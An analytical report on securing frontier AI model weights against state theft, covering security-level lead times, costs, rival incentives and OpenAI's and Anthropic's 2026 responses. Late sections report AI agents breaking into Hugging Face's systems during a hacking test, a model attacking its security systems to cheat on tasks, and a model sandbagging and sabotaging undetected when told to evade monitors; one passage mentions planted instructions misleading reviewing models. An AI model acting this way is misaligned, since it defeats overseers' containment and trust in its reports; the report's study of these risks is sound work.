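Nevo priced only the hardware and buildings. The Task Force's draft places every system that can reach the protected weights in a "Red Zone", which follows US government rules for rooms where staff handle intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, because a skilled spy can reconstruct data from them. The racks that process the weights need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts signal power by a factor of ten billion. Ordinary data centres have little of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such emissions outside classified settings.

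Vetting and isolating staff requires less spending on construction but disrupts the company more. Under the draft, a company sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company rescreens staff every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two must be there at all times.

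Thiergart doubts that the government's methods would suit AI companies. Clearances take too long, and many technical staff are not US citizens. Moving engineers to a secure site in the desert would be very hard because none want to go. The Task Force does not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely companies can monitor their employees.

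Slower research may be the largest drawback, and no one has published an estimate of the slowdown. Researchers would wait for approval to run experiments and use new tools. They could export less data, which would particularly hamper research into how models work internally, and they would see fewer results from other teams. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that safety research would suffer at least as much as other research, because much of it consists of probing the newest model. It also predicts that the slowdown would grow over time, because a company that cannot let its best model work freely inside the secure network loses the speed that the model would have added.

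RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how much of this slowdown is avoidable. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or infeasible. Some believed that a company could limit outgoing data without much inconvenience, while others believed that this would severely harm legitimate work and still not stop a theft. Anthropic's unpublished productivity measurements from its prototype environments could help settle the question.

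The Task Force tries to reduce the slowdown by dividing the secure network in two. Systems that read the weights sit in small "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run. Researchers and AI agents run most experiments in the larger network outside the enclaves, under looser rules.

The division makes training across several sites difficult, because each enclave must fit within one facility and can send out very little data. If two sites had to exchange two terabytes of updates at a limit of one megabyte a second (both figures are invented), each exchange would take 23 days. Staff would have to carry encrypted disks between the sites instead, and the Task Force concedes that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule.

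The remaining cost is lost product revenue. The Task Force designed its network for developing, training and internally using a model. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running a model for customers at SL5 at all. A spy can steal a second copy kept on public servers instead, so a company that wants SL5 for a model might have to stop selling it. How much revenue it would lose depends on the model. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model that automates AI research to be worth more to its developer for internal research than as a product.

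### What a company can add later and what it cannot

Many protections are changes to rules, software or network equipment. A company can reduce the number of people with access, require two people to approve sensitive operations, block unsigned code and restrict outgoing data after it has trained a model. Anthropic focused heavily on limiting outgoing data when it prepared for ASL-3. These measures are disruptive, but they do not require construction or new chips.

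Chips are the clearest example of what a company must settle in advance. At SL5, an AI chip has to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer it sits in. It needs its own secret identity, memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links to other chips and protection against physical tampering. Engineers must add these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. In March 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host's processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips did not claim that their chips could withstand physical attacks.

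A company that waits until it needs such chips therefore cannot buy them, and an update cannot add the missing hardware to the chips it already owns. The company has to state its requirements while the manufacturer is still choosing the architecture. Software can make up for some gaps. For example, a company could let its chips run only bundles of operations that it has checked in advance, so that an attacker could not leak the weights by combining individually harmless operations. This avoids waiting for the manufacturer but makes the system more complicated.

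A company can add guards, cameras and locked vestibules to an existing building, but shielding and a continuous barrier around a large hall of computers are much easier to include during construction. Nevo wanted officials to study which current facilities could be converted, and the Task Force wants builders to include shielding and barriers in their designs as far as practicable.

Supply chains would take the longest to secure, and any one company has the least control over them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that moving the manufacturing of data centre components to the United States would take years, and that Taiwan does most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips. Thiergart thinks there is no time for the move, and that companies will have to inspect and isolate components they cannot fully trust.

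### The period of exposure

How much these lead times matter depends on how early a company starts. Its warning time runs from the start of work to the day a model reaches the threshold that calls for the protection. The period of exposure is the time during which the model exists and the protection does not:

exposure = lead time − warning time

If the warning time is longer than the lead time, a company is not exposed. With a lead time of 36 months and 10 months of warning, it is exposed for 26 months, whether or not it halts development.

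Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met on 10 November, about eight and a half months later. OpenAI adopted version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025 and could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities on 7 August 2026, about 16 months later.

These starting dates favor the companies, because both had written about the problem earlier. Anthropic did so in October 2024, 25 months before it declared the threshold met, and OpenAI did so in December 2023, about 32 months before the August finding. The table shows how many months each company would have been exposed if it had begun building SL5 on each starting date.

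| Lead time | Anthropic, from February 2026 | Anthropic, from October 2024 | OpenAI, from April 2025 | OpenAI, from December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months, with slow preparations already complete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 months | 15.5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 36 months | 27.5 | 11 | 20 | 4 |
| 60 months | 51.5 | 35 | 44 | 28 |

If the work takes two years, either company could have been ready by starting when it first wrote about the problem. If it takes three years, Anthropic would have been exposed for 11 months and OpenAI for four. If they had started only with their more recent policies, both would have been exposed for most of a year or longer.

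The early start dates rely partly on hindsight. RAND did not publish its final report until 2024, and the Task Force's draft is from March 2026, so a company that began in 2023 would have had to work out much of the design itself. OpenAI has never decided that a Critical model needs SL5. Anthropic's declaration also rested on what it expected from future models, so the weights most worth stealing may not have existed yet in November. If so, Anthropic had more warning time and a shorter period of exposure.

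No published estimate allows the same calculation for SL4. The nearest comparison is ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, 20 months after first describing the standard. Anthropic probably did not work on it for that whole period, so the real lead time may be shorter. But SL4 requires more than ASL-3, and eight and a half months looks too short to build it from scratch.

Some individual measures could still have been in place. The sources do not give lead times for each measure, so the last two columns below are inferences from what it involves.

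| Measure | What sets the pace | Ready in 8.5 months? | Ready in 16 months? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer people with access; approval by two people | Management decisions and software | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on outgoing data | Network equipment and software; hardware enforcement may take longer | Largely | Yes |
| Small isolated research network | Setup and testing | As a prototype | Probably |
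| Deeper staff vetting | Interviews, legal review, hiring investigators | Partly | Probably, within private limits |
| Full-scale shielded data centre | Design and construction | No | Unlikely |
| Chips that protect weights from a compromised host | Decisions made before tapeout | No | No |

Anthropic's experience supports the entry for isolated networks, because the company had working prototypes about eight months after setting the goal. A company that took all the steps in the first four rows would be much harder to steal from, though a state planning a top-priority operation could still exploit the remaining gaps.

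Forecasts were not a reliable warning either. In February 2026, Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the old policy's highest thresholds within two years. Less than nine months later, the company declared that it had met its revised research threshold. A company that starts work only when a threshold looks close has to predict correctly both when it will reach the threshold and how long the work will take.

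By early December 2026, 22 months after first recommending SL4, Google had not yet declared that the threshold for that level had been met.

### Whether AI could shorten the work

AI could speed up the software part considerably. Leading developers may have up to billions of lines of code, and Nevo wants defenders to audit it, rewrite insecure components and prove mathematically that important parts behave correctly. Current models can do much of this work. In May 2025, Thiergart pointed out that someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, and models have improved greatly since then.

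AI could also make it practical to replace outside software with small internal tools, leaving a spy fewer suppliers to corrupt. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* was sceptical of this in 2025 because new tools have fewer users to find their flaws, and it expected this disadvantage to last at least a couple of years. Automated testing may have reduced the disadvantage sooner.

But faster programming does not shorten the whole project if something else finishes last. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software takes 24 months, the building takes 30, and both start together. If AI makes the software work three times as fast, it finishes in eight months, but the company still waits 30 months for the building. AI may also help engineers design chips and facilities, but faster design does not by itself speed up manufacturing, construction or background interviews.

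Attackers can also target the defenders' AI. The Task Force warns that an attacker could hide instructions in code or data to mislead the models that review it, and it considers reliably detecting these instructions an unsolved research problem. Nevo adds that attackers can use a new tool immediately, while defenders have to test and approve it first. AI assistance is thus a good reason to expect SL4's software earlier than older estimates imply, but it does little to justify postponing decisions about chips and buildings.

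### Infeasible or slow

These estimates could mean either that state-proof security is infeasible, so no company could honestly promise it, or that it takes a long time to build, so a company that wanted it had to start early.

Karnofsky makes the best case for the first. He describes the old ASL-4 goals as daunting and abstract, and says Anthropic's realistic choices were to gamble on measures that would probably waste a lot of effort or to improve security gradually and hope for more time. He also questions whether protecting weights is the best use of a security team, which might do more good by fixing many ordinary weaknesses. Parts of SL5 are outside a company's control, including government vetting and trustworthy supply chains. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts were right about top-priority operations, no amount of preparation would be enough.

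For most of the work, however, the evidence fits the second conclusion better. Karnofsky's claim is about time, since he finds no plausible path within two years without a pause. RAND wrote that SL5 was impossible "currently", and advised any organisation that might need a high level within a few years to start the slowest measures while still finishing the lower levels. Until its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy also called its higher safeguards achievable.

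In a forum comment in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, Mahajan argues that Anthropic should have known from RAND's report, available by 2024, that version 2 of its policy would fail, and that the wider safety community missed this too. Karnofsky writes that he had doubts even earlier, when he first promoted such policies. He thought security that could stop a state was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, but he hoped companies would start working towards it and eventually find a solution.

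A company that starts early might pay for shielding that later research shows to be unnecessary. The Task Force has not yet settled how much shielding the racks need or whether to isolate the weights by rack, room or building. But *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to heads of security, argues that a company that delays until security is critical will have to make its engineers use whatever it can put together quickly, which would hurt productivity more than starting early would. Nevo argues that developing the tools in advance does not by itself slow AI research, because a company can wait to switch them on.

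These estimates justify refusing to guarantee SL5 by a particular date, but they don't justify promising nothing, because a company controls many of the early steps and could commit to them separately. It could put the chip features into its purchase contracts, open a small shielded site and set up a vetting programme, each by a date that an auditor could check. The case for refusing is weaker for SL4, because neither RAND nor the Task Force considers government help essential to reaching it.

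## Whether one company's security helps if its rivals stay weak

Even if a company could reach SL4 by itself, Anthropic and Google both doubt that society would gain much while other developers stayed less secure. Google calls the safety and security of frontier models a "global public good", meaning something that benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it. Neither company sets out its reasoning step by step, but the argument they share seems to be:

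1. A state that wants a highly capable model needs to steal only one.
2. It will take the one with the weakest protection.
3. A developer that spends heavily on protecting its own model therefore does little to reduce the danger to society.
4. The effort may also slow that developer down and cost it its lead.

Anthropic worries mostly about the lead. Google writes more generally about costs to innovation.

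### How close the next-best model is

If other models are nearly as good as the best one, a state needs only one of them. It could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, or steal a closed model from a company with weaker security.

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for 3 December with an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison in May, and its *Open-weight models* lists a later one for hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in July for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on tests whose questions are public with results on private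 tests.

| Source | Ability measured | How far the best open-weight models trailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days (177 for the best American one) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
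| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The smallest figure probably understates what a thief would gain, because all these comparisons use released closed models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a spy inside a company's network could take. The gap may also widen. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models, which include the best open-weight one, could fall up to nine months behind.

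In hacking, the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only a closed model from almost seven months earlier, though AISI had fewer of these tests and considers them weaker evidence. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

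Still, a state can do a lot of damage without stealing anything. According to Epoch AI, a later version, GLM-5.3, created working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

The leading closed models are close to one another in capability. On Epoch's index in May, OpenAI's best model scored about 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, while the best open-weight model scored 152. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. A spy who failed to steal OpenAI's best model could have stolen one almost as good from any of the other three companies.

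These scores support the companies' argument as it applies to general-purpose models, but less so for the models that most need SL4. A few points on an index could separate a model that can automate AI research from one that still needs human researchers. A fixed delay also matters more when progress speeds up. If the leader's pace doubled, a model 93 days behind would be missing as much progress as the leader now makes in 186 days.

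Protecting a company's closed model does little to stop a state from catching up if the state can download one that is just as good. In May, at least four companies had a closed model that scored above the best open-weight one. An agreement among the few companies ahead of the open models would give society most of the benefit, although Google wants the whole field to adopt its recommendations.

### Whether a thief goes for the weakest company

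A leading cyber power can mount enough routine operations in a year to try every leading developer several times, so it doesn't have to choose among them. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* predicts that states will "pay any cost to infiltrate the AI labs" once they understand what the models are worth. If states target every developer, a company that improves its security lowers its own risk of theft without much changing its rivals' risk.

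A state can run only a few top-priority operations, so it has to choose targets for them, and strong security at one company may lead it to attack another instead. But a sensible attacker would consider the value of each model as well as the difficulty of stealing it. It might spend years on the best-protected developer if only that developer had a model that could automate research.

There is little direct evidence of how spies choose among AI companies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* summarises a talk that cites a case in which thieves obtained fighter-jet designs through less secure defence contractors. This shows that attackers look for the weakest point of access. But the contractors were working on the same aircraft, whereas rival AI developers have different models. The closest parallel in AI is a company that guards its own servers well but keeps another copy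 of the same weights with a less secure cloud provider. The case is therefore a better reason for a company to secure every copy of its own model than to wait for its rivals to improve their security.

### An example with two developers

Suppose that a leader and one rival each have a model, and a state tries to steal both. The leader's chance of losing its model is *p* and the rival's is *q*. The theft of the leader's model would cause harm *H*, and the theft of the rival's would cause a smaller or equal harm *h*. If the state gets both, it uses the better one, so the harm is *H*. Then:

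expected harm = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*qh*

If the leader cuts its chance of theft by *d*, the expected harm falls by *d*(*H* − *qh*). The leader's security is therefore worth less when the rival's model is more dangerous (higher *h*) or easier to steal (higher *q*).

All the figures in the table are invented. *H* is 100, and the leader cuts its chance of a theft from 50 to 10 per cent. The last column assumes instead that the state attacks only the company from which it expects to gain the most.

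| Harm from rival's model | Rival's chance of a theft | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Reduction if the state tries both | Reduction if it picks one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 52.5 | 14.5 | 72% | 80% |
| 10 | 95% | 54.8 | 18.6 | 66% | 80% |
| 100 | 50% | 75 | 55 | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 97.5 | 95.5 | 2% | 0% |

Securing the leader's model removes most of the expected harm if the rival's model is far less dangerous, even if the rival's model is almost certain to be stolen. But if the two models are equally dangerous and the rival's is almost certain to be stolen, securing the leader's achieves almost nothing.

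The companies' case is stronger when there are more rivals. If the leader had three equal rivals, each with a 50 per cent chance of having its model stolen, the state would have an 87.5 per cent chance of getting at least one of their models. Securing the leader would reduce the expected harm by only about 5 per cent. The field looked rather like this in May, with four companies close together. If one developer reaches automated research well before the others, the first two rows are a better guide, and that developer's security matters a great deal whatever its rivals do.

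### What the marginal risk argument counts

A marginal risk argument compares what attackers could do with a model to what they could do without it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to the release of open models, concluding that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. Google reasons similarly about theft, saying it may adjust a security level if comparable public models are less well protected, because "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited".

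The formula shows when this is right. The leader should subtract *qh*, the harm from the rival's model multiplied by the chance that a state steals it. That chance is effectively 100 per cent for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but lower for a closed model, even a poorly secured one. A company that assumes a state already has a rival's poorly secured model will therefore underestimate the value of its own security.

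The argument also fails when every company uses it. Suppose two developers each have a 95 per cent chance of losing their model to theft, and the harm is 100 whether one or both models are stolen. The expected harm is 99.75. If one company made theft of its model impossible, the expected harm would fall only to 95, so each can truthfully say that its own weak security adds just 4.75. These contributions total 9.5, which leaves about 90 of the expected harm attributed to neither company.

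Companies would also need good measurements to make the argument honestly. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available. To make that comparison for theft, a company would have to know how capable its rivals' models are and how likely a state is to steal them. It can test the models its rivals have released, but it knows little about its rivals' defences.

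Some benefits of a company's security don't depend on its rivals. Google writes that its security measures also guard against unauthorised changes to a model and against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. If an attacker secretly altered Google's model, that model's users would be in danger however well OpenAI guarded its own models.

### What the leader stands to lose

Anthropic's fear of losing its lead is about pausing. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, and closed rivals are closer still, so a company that paused for a few months could lose its lead. But a company can build much of SL4 while it continues to train models, though it would still lose some speed.

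A company with weak security can also lose its lead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that America's advantage over China depends on protecting models that companies have not yet released. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a foreign competitor, and a theft would wipe out that lead. If better security cut the chance of a theft from 50 to 10 per cent, it would preserve 40 per cent of that lead on average, or about five weeks. The company should therefore accept a delay of up to five weeks to improve its security if its main concern is that competitor. If it is more concerned about a domestic rival that would gain nothing from the theft, the whole delay is a loss.

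Better security could also intensify the race between AI developers. Winning is worth less if anyone can steal the winner's model. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that secure weights would make a lead last longer, which gives everyone a stronger reason to race for it. The paper presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't claim that it is likely or that it outweighs the benefits of security.

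### Private reasons to pay

A company has commercial reasons to protect its weights, as well as social ones. The weights are its most valuable trade secret, and a competitor with a stolen copy could sell the same service. Customers are already willing to consider cheaper models. AISI calculated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that did worse on the test. Customers also want a supplier that can keep their data safe, and a government that uses a model for secret work has good reason to demand strong protection against spies.

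But these reasons probably don't justify SL4 on their own. An intelligence service that steals a model may use it in secret and never compete for customers, so the company could lose little money even if the theft does enormous harm to others. A model's commercial value also fades quickly, since an open-weight model may match it within months. Customers care mainly about their own data, which a company can protect without SL4's hardware defences. Government buyers are the most promising exception, but only if their contracts specify how well the company must guard its weights.

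Companies' own interests seem to have led them to pay for protection against criminals and some spies, but nobody has shown that those interests would lead them to pay for more. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most companies at SL2 or SL3 and argued that the cost of reaching SL5 gives them the wrong incentives.

### Waiting for one another

If each company waits for the others to reach SL4 before starting, none will start. Whether a promise can break this deadlock depends on what the companies want.

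In the example with two equal models, each with a 50 per cent chance of being stolen, the first company to improve its security reduces expected harm from 75 to 55, a gain of 20. If the second company then does the same, expected harm falls to 19, a further gain of 36. Security is therefore worth more to society when the other company already has it. Suppose the work costs each company the equivalent of 25 units of harm, and each cares as much about harm to society as about its own costs. Neither would improve its security first, for a gain of only 20, but either would do so once the other had, because the gain would then be 36.

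Economists call this an assurance problem. Each party is willing to act if it is confident that the others will too, and a credible public promise can be enough to solve the problem.

If each company counts only half of the harm to society, following the other company is worth only 18, less than the cost of 25, so each does better by staying weak whatever the other does. Yet if both acted, each would gain 28 for a cost of 25, and both would be better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't solve it, because each company has a reason to break its promise once the other has kept its own.

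Anthropic's Karnofsky is more pessimistic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he sees the race to powerful AI as neither a coordination problem nor a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks that if a leading company paused, some companies close behind would treat the pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, Anthropic's condition that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk may never be met. But he was writing about pausing or slowing down, and a rival has less to exploit if the leader improves its security without slowing much.

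AI companies' past conduct gives them some reason not to trust each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found they had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done least on model weight security.

But companies do sometimes follow a rival's example. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and says that some companies have since added filters like its own against biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own account, and publishing a framework costs far less than building SL4. Still, these examples suggest that at least some rivals respond to more than immediate advantage.

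A conditional promise is more likely to start cooperation if it depends on what others promise than on what they have already built. For example, Anthropic could announce that it will begin work on SL4 on a certain date if Google, OpenAI and Meta publish the same promise by then. If all four did so, the condition would be met without anyone having to go first. Neither Anthropic nor Google has made a promise like this, since both base their conditions on the protections their competitors already have.

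A developer could also adopt safeguards without waiting for its rivals, then drop them if none follow. METR's original proposal for safety frameworks, which Karnofsky quotes, was roughly this. A developer could drop its safeguards if less careful companies made keeping them too dangerous and it had tried every other way to reduce the risk. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that language because he thinks tests would reveal the danger less clearly than the proposal implied.

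Applied to security, this approach need not be very expensive. A company could adopt one SL4 measure, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, have an outside auditor confirm that it works, and take the next step only if its rivals did the same. If they refused, the company would have paid for one measure and would still be harder to steal from.

The first company to act might also make it easier for governments to require the same of everyone. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. If every company waits for the others, officials who want to set a standard will have no working example of SL4.

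## What happened when models reached the highest thresholds

Two of the three companies had to apply their highest thresholds in 2026. In September, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its hacking skills. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Neither company had published a security standard for stopping state-level attackers. OpenAI had promised to halt development in this situation and Anthropic had not, so comparing the two cases gives some idea of how much such a promise changes.

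### Astra: from a possible Critical rating to release

OpenAI was already dealing with an accident when the first worrying results for its model Astra came in. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had turned off its usual product safeguards for the test. In response to the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each training run, test or other computing job before letting it resume.

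On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company introduced stricter security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

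On 18 August, OpenAI said this had led it to pause reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued because it met the new requirements, but many other Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone took extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models used.

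OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, OpenAI gave the model 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

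These are the skills that make a state's hackers hard to stop. For SL4, RAND assumes an attacker who knows many flaws that the software's makers have not found. Astra can find such flaws for anyone who can run it without safeguards, so a state that stole it could use it to break into the company that trains the next model.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical and two days after confirming that it was. The company limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend them to more people who defend systems.

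### Which of the measures would stop a thief

Most of the measures OpenAI announced in these weeks were for containment, which aims to stop a model from doing harm from inside the company's own systems. Some of them also help prevent people from copying the model, which is a separate aim. The right-hand columns below are inferences from what each measure does.

| Measure OpenAI described | Against a misbehaving model | Against someone stealing the weights |
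| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandboxes for code that a model has written | Keep the code away from other systems | Block one route from a hijacked workload to the weights |
| Cutting risky workloads off from the internet | Stops the model from reaching outside targets | Stops a thief from sending files out through those workloads |
| Fewer shared services and standing privileges, better security logs | Leave the model less to take over | Leave a human intruder less to take over |
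| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | Detects and interrupts harmful activity | Helps only if the thief works through the model |
| Stronger protection and encryption of weights | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out | Protects stored copies directly |
| Refusals, misuse filters and limits on users' accounts | Reduce harmful behaviour | Do little once the thief has the weights |

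OpenAI wrote very little about protecting the weights. On 7 August, it listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its new controls. At the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentioned "checkpoint encryption". A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. OpenAI did not describe either measure further in these posts. Its Frontier Governance Framework had already stated in May that it encrypted unreleased weights in storage and in transit, so it is hard to tell how much the August measures added.

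Encryption protects a file only while nobody is using it. A spy who copies an encrypted checkpoint also needs the key. The spy could try to get the key from an employee or from the system that manages it, or could attack a computer that has already decrypted the weights to run the model. Confidential computing, one of RAND's main measures for SL4, is meant to prevent that last kind of attack. OpenAI doesn't mention it in any of its four posts about Astra.

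When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, it named two ways Astra could cause severe harm. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. A state that stole Astra would fall under the first, but the safeguards OpenAI set out for misuse were refusals, filters, and restrictions on risky accounts, none of which would stop a thief for long. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

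OpenAI also tested containment by giving the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, a setup modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI published no comparable result for theft, such as whether hired attackers had tried and failed to reach the model weights. It could have named the class of attacker while keeping the other details of such a test secret, which it has good reason to do.

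Containment may also be weaker against a spy. Astra has better control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules on its own, but an intruder who had taken over one of the company's internal agents would be instructing it to evade monitoring, as OpenAI did in the tests.

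### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Under its framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard, and it had to sufficiently minimise the risks during development.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical security standard. The closest thing is the requirements for research workloads that it described on 18 August. OpenAI calls these its strictest level of safeguards and applied them to all work on Astra and other hacking models. It has not said that these requirements are the Critical standard, though it could reasonably argue that they are.

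OpenAI also did not stop all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". Under a strict reading, OpenAI broke its promise if any Astra training continued after 7 August, unless it had already specified the standard. It may have done so, because the day after its finding it could sort Astra's workloads into those that met its new controls and those that did not. It must therefore have had some requirements ready, probably because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also has a technical defence, because the duty applies once a model reaches Critical, and until 1 September the company had said only that Astra might have reached it.

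OpenAI probably met its promise as written for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model. It held back the work that failed its requirements, made real sacrifices, and published some evidence that the safeguards worked. It also did not invoke its right to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's carelessness. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it met its promise on theft by a state. OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release, but did not say which thieves it had considered.

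The promise to halt gave OpenAI a reason to finish the new controls quickly, but the Hugging Face incident also influenced the company's response. OpenAI dates the two-week training pause from that incident, so it might have paused even if Astra had scored lower.

The speed of the work partly supports specifying a standard late. Within weeks, OpenAI isolated workloads, removed privileges and built monitoring that an earlier standard might not have included, because the company learned from the accident what it needed. But it learned about models breaking out, so it gave little attention to theft. A standard written in advance might have corrected this by listing the attackers OpenAI had to stop, including those that had not yet caused an incident. This is a guess, because no developer had written such a standard by then and OpenAI cannot be compared with one that had.

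Twenty-seven days was also far too short for any security measure that requires new chips or buildings. The period that mattered was longer, because Astra's weights already existed when OpenAI tested the model in early August. Until then, the company had guarded them under whatever controls it used for High models. After the release, it had to run copies of the weights on more machines to serve the public, which gave a thief more places to attack.

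### What Anthropic's security leaves out

Anthropic has been more open about the attackers it cannot stop. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers February to July. The security blog rud.is summarises the 186-page report's appendix on weight security in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's ASL-3 protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets that bar.

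Anthropic listed ten controls that protect the model weights. Two people must approve access. Staff need hardware security keys and authorised devices, and logins to accounts with special cloud privileges expire after an hour. Only approved programs can run, and Anthropic restricts where it stores data in the cloud. It also limits how fast data can leave, divides its network into segments, rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations, and monitors all of this centrally for unusual activity.

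Nearly all of these controls protect directly against theft, so the list is much more informative than OpenAI's brief references to encryption. But the controls depend heavily on software. For example, a program might withhold the weights until two employees approve a request. An attacker might use one unpublished flaw to get into an employee's laptop, a second to reach the network segment that holds the weights, and a third to take over the program, and would then need neither employee's approval. This is why RAND moves the critical protections into hardware at SL4.

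Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls and did not identify which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have limitations, but not whether those limitations are trivial or would let a competent spy through. The company has good reason not to publish a list of its weak points.

Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. Attackers will have more places to try as it adds computing capacity from several providers, whose security varies. Models are also improving faster than defences. Finally, Anthropic's own safeguards increase the incentive to steal. The company has tightened its checks on customers and made it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers, so a state that wants Claude's abilities without restrictions has fewer alternatives to taking the weights.

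Anthropic's limits on who can use its models depend on the weights not being stolen. It offers Claude Mythos 5, which is strong at hacking, only to invited organisations, and sells Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to rud.is, the two models have identical weights and differ only in that Fable 5 has broader filters. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking skills, so they do not trigger any security recommendation. OpenAI slowed its work when it found that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's policy would not recommend SL4 for a model just because it was equally skilled at hacking. Anthropic did hold Mythos 5 back from general release while it built the filters for Fable 5. This limited who could use the model but did not change how well the company guarded its weights.

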